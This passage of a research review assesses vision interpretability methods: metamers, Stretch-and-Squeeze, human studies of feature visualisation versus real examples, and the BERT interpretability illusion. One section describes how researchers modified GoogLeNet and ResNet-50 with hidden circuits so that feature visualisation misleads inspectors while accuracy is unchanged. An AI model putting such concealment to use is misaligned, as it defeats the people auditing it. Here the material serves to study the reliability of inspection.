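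They then counted how often about 25 other networks gave the metamer the same label as the networks that produced it. Metamers from a set of four convolutional networks, and from a set of three adversarially trained ones, remained recognisable even at the deepest of the three layers. Average scores were 48 per cent for the early layer, 55 for the middle and 42 for the late. In most of the group's previous experiments, late-layer metamers scored below 20 per cent.

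Transformers behaved differently. Four ordinary transformers together produced late-layer metamers that looked neither natural nor recognisable. Four adversarially trained ones produced metamers that looked natural to the researchers and scored well on several automatic measures of image quality, but other networks often mislabelled them. An image can therefore look natural without keeping what other networks need to identify it.

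Lukas and colleagues had no human participants, so "more recognisable" here means more recognisable to other networks. Given the strong correlation in the 2023 experiments, people would probably find the inputs more recognisable too, but people and networks could well disagree in the case of the robust transformers.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using several networks. The single convolutional network, VGG19, was not in the set of four, so some of the gain could come from the choice of networks. Testing each of the four alone would show whether it does.

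In a further test, the researchers drew 100 random sets of two to ten networks from a collection of 31 and matched a middle layer. The average score was 75 per cent. They report that including transformers lowered a set's score, but their table lists no negative effects, and the largest increase, about 12 points, is for an adversarially trained transformer. Either the table is missing minus signs or the claim about transformers is too broad.

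Even if combining networks reliably produces recognisable images, it doesn't improve any of the networks. Each still has its own unrecognisable metamers, which the combined search avoids.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduced Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that, unlike a search from noise, explicitly optimises for difference from a reference image. It looks for images that are as far as possible from the reference in one layer ("stretch") while keeping the response of a single unit in a later layer as similar as possible ("squeeze"). The unit is usually the one that produces the logit for a class, such as "cup".

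This condition is much looser than the one a metamer must meet. It holds one of the thousand logits roughly constant and lets the others vary, so the method doesn't guarantee that "cup" remains the top label.

The images come from a generator that turns 4,096 numbers into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts those numbers using only the units' responses, without gradients. Tausani and colleagues hope to use the method on neurons in living brains, where nobody can compute gradients, but so far they have tested it only on artificial networks.

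The algorithm favours images that are far from the reference but change the unit's response little. These goals can conflict, so it ranks a candidate lower if another beats it on both. Suppose three images lie at distances of 270, 250 and 240 from the reference, and change the response by 34, 20 and 25 per cent. The third ranks below the second, which is further away and changes the response less. The first two rank equally because each is better on one goal.

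The reference for each of 77 class units in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an image synthesised to excite that unit as strongly as possible. When the search pushed pixel values away from the reference, each colour value in the resulting images typically differed from it by 70 per cent of the range from black to white. Rotating, shifting or resizing the reference produced smaller differences. The unit's response to the search's images was 34 per cent lower on average, so it was only loosely "the same".

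Stretching the pixels mostly changed the image's brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the object's pose or the number of objects. To check this impression, Tausani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify from the images which of the three layers the search had stretched. Using a few tens of numbers to describe each image, the classifier was almost always right for the ordinary ResNet-50 and right more than 80 per cent of the time for the adversarially trained one. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

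That classifier measures only how the three groups differ from one another. To measure variation within each group, the researchers estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a set of images varies, for one class unit. It was lowest for images made by stretching the pixels and highest for those made by stretching the middle layer, though this order may not hold for other classes. An estimate that allows for curved sets was about a tenth of one that assumes flat sets, so the images probably lie on a strongly curved surface.

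Twenty-five people then sorted images from 12 classes. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the ordinary one, whichever layer the search had stretched. The advantage shrank as the stretched layer got deeper, because images from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise and those from the ordinary network became easier.

Stretch-and-Squeeze uses the chosen layer differently from the metamer experiments, so the second trend need not contradict their finding that deeper layers gave less recognisable images. A metamer matches the original in the chosen layer, while Stretch-and-Squeeze moves as far from the original as it can in that layer and always matches the same unit near the output.

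Six other network architectures also classified the images, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained versions all did well or badly on the same kinds of image as people did, but only some of the ordinary versions did.

Recognisability does not decline with depth in every adversarially trained network. It declined in the network above, which was trained against changes limited in total size. In another network, trained against changes limited at each pixel, the images stayed as recognisable with depth or became more so, although only other networks judged them.

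The generator also affects how recognisable the images are. Images that strongly excite an ordinary network usually contain fine, noise-like patterns, but these images had none, which Tausani and colleagues attribute to the generator's training on natural pictures. The generator therefore acts much like the natural-looking regulariser that Nanda and colleagues warned about, and a search over raw pixels might find far less recognisable images with the same response. The comparison between the two networks is safer because both used the same generator. Testing whether the opposite trends with depth also come from the networks would require repeating the experiment with a different generator.

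## Whether synthesised images tell people more than real examples do

The participants in the metamer experiments had to recognise what a synthesised image showed, but researchers who inspect a network usually want to predict how it will respond to other pictures. They could also do this by looking at real photographs that produce a strong response, which is easier than synthesising images.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that synthesising images by optimisation separates the causes of a network's response from things that merely accompany them. Feature visualisation uses gradient ascent to create an image that makes one part of a network, often a unit such as a single filter in a convolutional layer, respond as strongly as possible. If the photographs that excite a unit most all show baseballs, the unit might respond to baseballs or only to stripes.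 The photographs contain both, but an optimised image needs only what raises the response.

Most experiments that tested this on people used units inside a network, so they are only indirect evidence about class outputs. A class output combines many units, and people already know from its name roughly what should activate it.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared how well synthetic images and photographs help people predict what excites units in GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, and had to pick the one that excited a unit strongly over one that excited it very weakly. Some trials had no reference images. In the others, the participant also saw nine images that excited the unit strongly and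 nine that excited it weakly, either all synthetic or all photographs. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with such networks, and covered 45 units. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs, 82 per cent with synthetic images and close to 50 per cent with neither. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. The researchers had included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that photographs worked better than synthetic images.

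A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, gave the same result. Participants scored 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with synthesised images when they saw the full set of references, and 73 and about 65 per cent when they saw a single reference that strongly excited the unit. The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the ten experts.

However, the reference photographs came from the same dataset as the test photographs, and both were extreme examples. If a stripe detector responds most strongly to baseballs in ImageNet, the right answer will probably be another baseball, so someone who wrongly thinks the unit detects baseballs will still choose correctly. The task therefore measures how well people predict responses to ImageNet photographs, not whether they have found the cause of those responses. Borowski and colleagues defend the task by arguing that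 explanations are mainly meant to cover natural inputs.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which knowing what causes a unit to respond should matter more. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responds to a dog's snout, for example, covering the snout should reduce the response more than covering an ear.

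The main analysis used 50 online participants for each kind of reference image: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. The table compares the results with those of the earlier task.

| Task | Photographs | Synthetic images | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the exciting photograph, first experiment | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
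| Same task, second experiment | 91% | 72% | Not tested |
| Choose the less harmful patch | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

Photographs had helped people more than synthetic images before, but in the new task neither kind had an advantage. Neither improved much on the 60 per cent of answers that people got right without any references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right about 63 per cent of the time. Mixing photographs with synthetic images didn't clearly help either.

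Low effort is unlikely to explain the small gains, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. But the task may have been too coarse to reveal the benefit that Olah and colleagues had in mind. Every patch was 90 pixels square, so one that covered a snout might also cover much of the face. The experiment gives no evidence that synthetic images reveal causes better than photographs do, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for finer details.

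### Newer networks and newer human studies

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task on a much larger scale. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Synthetic images did not help more than photographs for any network. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more useful than those from an ordinary one, but photographs were still far more helpful. Adversarial training had similarly made metamers easier to recognise.

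With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply when the two test photographs were less extreme. Seeing what excites a unit most therefore helped people much less with the moderate responses that most photographs produce.

Even the 80 per cent may overstate what people had learned. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which should give almost no information about what excites it. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a transformer. They could rule out whichever test photograph resembled the weakly exciting references.

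This shortcut may have contributed to the advantage of photographs in the 2020 study, where adding weakly exciting references helped more when the references were photographs. It can't explain the whole advantage, because participants also did better with photographs when they saw one strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones.

In their main study, Colin and colleagues used tasks that participants couldn't solve by ruling out a wrong option. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of where a feature appeared in the photographs. Some then clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. Everyone saw both kinds of image, so the results can't show which helped more. The results also show that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. Of the six networks tested, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence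 in the description task but the lowest score in the clicking task.

Two recent attempts to improve synthetic images also compared them only with other synthetic images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave and optimises only their positions, which keeps the result closer to a natural image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO modelled on the 2021 experiment. This test used class outputs from three networks, so it is closer than the 2021 experiment to studying the inputs behind a label.

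*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further by adjusting an image until its activations are distributed like those of real photographs. For a class output, it uses photographs chosen at random from that class. The results are easier to understand than those of older methods, but they depend on the photographs. If most photographs of a bird contain grass, the synthetic image may contain grass even when the classifier ignores it. For units inside the network, *VITAL* reduces this risk by giving more weight to activations that affect the chosen unit. Still, the more closely a synthetic image copies real photographs, the less it helps people distinguish what the network responds to from what usually appears with it.

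### When a dataset suggests the wrong meaning

Real examples can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the language network BERT, whose final layer represents each sentence by 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values in four datasets: Quora questions, two collections from Wikipedia, and online novels.

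Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each source. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In those from the novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or a bag. Anyone who used only one source could have confidently misinterpreted the neuron.

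To see how common this was, pairs of people looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both people found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. But neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. People also found patterns about as often for random weighted combinations of neurons, in 82 per cent of sets. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a particular neuron to represent a particular concept.

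The illusion arises partly because BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers. Suppose it used only two numbers, and the first was the activation of the neuron being studied. Quora might contain a cluster of song questions near (5, 9) and a cluster of recipe questions near (2, 7), while Wikipedia had dated events near (5, −9) and descriptions of animals near (1, −6). The top ten sentences would all be about songs in Quora and dated events in Wikipedia. A sentence at (5, 0) would activate the neuron just as much and might be about neither topic. The top sentences come from whichever cluster extends furthest in the chosen direction, and each source has different clusters.

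Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's embeddings which source a sentence came from, and top sentences tended to lie closer together when people had found a pattern in them. Differences between readers were a third cause, as some found patterns much more readily than others.

The neurons did carry some meaning. Within any one source, in 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron-and-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's value rose. The trend ran in the same direction in all four sources for only about 1.6 per cent of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce. Some of what a neuron responds to is therefore general, but a list of top examples from one source doesn't show which part.

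This experiment used text, and the researchers suggest looking for the same effect in images. The explanation is not specific to language. The highest-scoring pictures for a class in one photograph collection may share a background or camera angle that is less common elsewhere. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) concludes that researchers should choose the dataset carefully or check an explanation on several datasets.

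Even within one dataset, looking only at the highest-scoring examples can miss a classifier's biases. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examines units near the end of a classifier, including its class outputs. In one demonstration, a network's known bias was visible in examples with middling scores but not in the top examples. The classifier is less confident about the middling examples, and they are more likely to include cases that break the usual association, such as an object on an unusual background.

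### Synthetic and real inputs can take different routes

A synthetic image may produce a strong response through a different path in the network than real photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed this by deliberately building networks in which it happens. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the normal class output for photographs and the response of some other unit for synthetic images.

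The modified network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, but feature visualisation now produced the wrong picture for each class, or even the Mona Lisa. A second method needed no such detector, because synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay inactive until the response exceeds any seen for photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 didn't change. Someone who controls a network could therefore hide its behaviour from an inspector who relied on these pictures.

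These networks show what is possible but not what ordinary training produces, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet, using pictures synthesised for its class outputs. In each layer, they compared the activations for a class's synthetic picture with those for real photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two of different classes would score 0. For example, if two cat photographs had a correlation of 0.5, a cat and an aeroplane 0.3, and a synthetic cat and a real cat 0.32, the score would be 0.1.

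The score was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and then rose. In most layers, then, a synthetic picture of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. This is consistent with Suhail and colleagues' finding that generated and real digits activate different units. A metamer avoids the problem from the matched layer onwards.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their measurement supports a weaker claim, because it includes every unit in a layer, even those that don't affect the label. Photographs of aeroplanes share a blue sky as well as wings. A synthetic picture of only wings could score low because it left out the sky, even though Olah and colleagues wanted synthesis to leave out such things. Repeating the comparison with only the units that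 contribute to the class score would help to show whether a low score comes from a useful omission like this or from the network processing the picture differently from a photograph.

### What the most exciting images leave undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what feature visualisation could guarantee if it worked perfectly, returning the images with the highest and lowest possible responses along with the responses themselves. Guessing that every other image's response is halfway between those two would never be wrong by more than half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no method using only these two images and their responses can guarantee a smaller error. Nor can any such method guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's response is closer to the highest or the lowest.

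The three-pixel classifier shows why. Its logit, 2a − b, is highest for the image (1, 0, 0), where it is 2, and lowest for (0, 1, 0), where it is −1. Another classifier with the logit a − 2b + 1 has the same highest and lowest values at the same two images, so someone who studied only those images could not tell the classifiers apart. But they give different labels to the dark image (0, 0.2, 0), where the first has a logit of −0.2 and the second has a logit of 0.6.

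Assuming that the function is linear doesn't help here, because both classifiers are linear. The researchers found that a guarantee requires much stronger knowledge. If a linear function has only one input, its two extremes determine it exactly. Someone who knows that the response changes slowly enough between similar images can at least tell whether it will be closer to the highest or the lowest response.

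The theorem concerns the worst case, so people can still learn from feature visualisation, as the participants who scored 82 per cent clearly did. The theorem doesn't favour photographs as such either, since a list of the ten photographs that produce the strongest responses also leaves most of the function undetermined. Real examples have an advantage when researchers draw them at random from the inputs a classifier will receive, because the classifier's error rate on that sample is a statistical estimate of its error rate in use. Researchers lose that advantage when they search for the strongest responses, whether over pixels or over a dataset.

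### When each kind of example is better evidence

The human studies suggest that real examples are better than synthesised images for predicting how a network will treat ordinary photographs. Real examples were more helpful in the task that tested this most directly, and they don't depend on choices about how to optimise an image. The BERT results suggest taking examples from several sources, and the work on middling scores suggests including examples from below the top of the range.

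Synthesised inputs are better evidence than real examples of what else a classifier accepts, because a dataset may contain nothing similar to them. Any input that receives a label belongs to that label's decision region, even if the classifier computes the label differently for synthesised inputs than for photographs. That difference matters only when someone uses a synthesised input to explain why a photograph receives the same label.

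To find the cause of a prediction, researchers need to change the input and observe the effect, as Kıral and colleagues did when they recoloured photographs of goldfish. In the 2021 study, neither synthesised nor real images helped people much to predict the effect of such a change, but synthesised images can still suggest which change to try. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm, and combining it with other methods, including real examples. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because someone can also manipulate a network so that its top real examples are misleading.

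None of these experiments tested people on inputs unlike the dataset, which is where varied synthesised examples should help most. One could show some participants photographs that a classifier confidently assigns to a class, and show others varied synthesised inputs with the same label and confidence. Both groups would then predict the classifier's labels for pictures from another source, such as drawings, unfamiliar objects or evolved patterns. Photographs might no longer help people more than synthesised inputs do on such pictures, particularly if the synthesised inputs came from several methods and so didn't all share one style.
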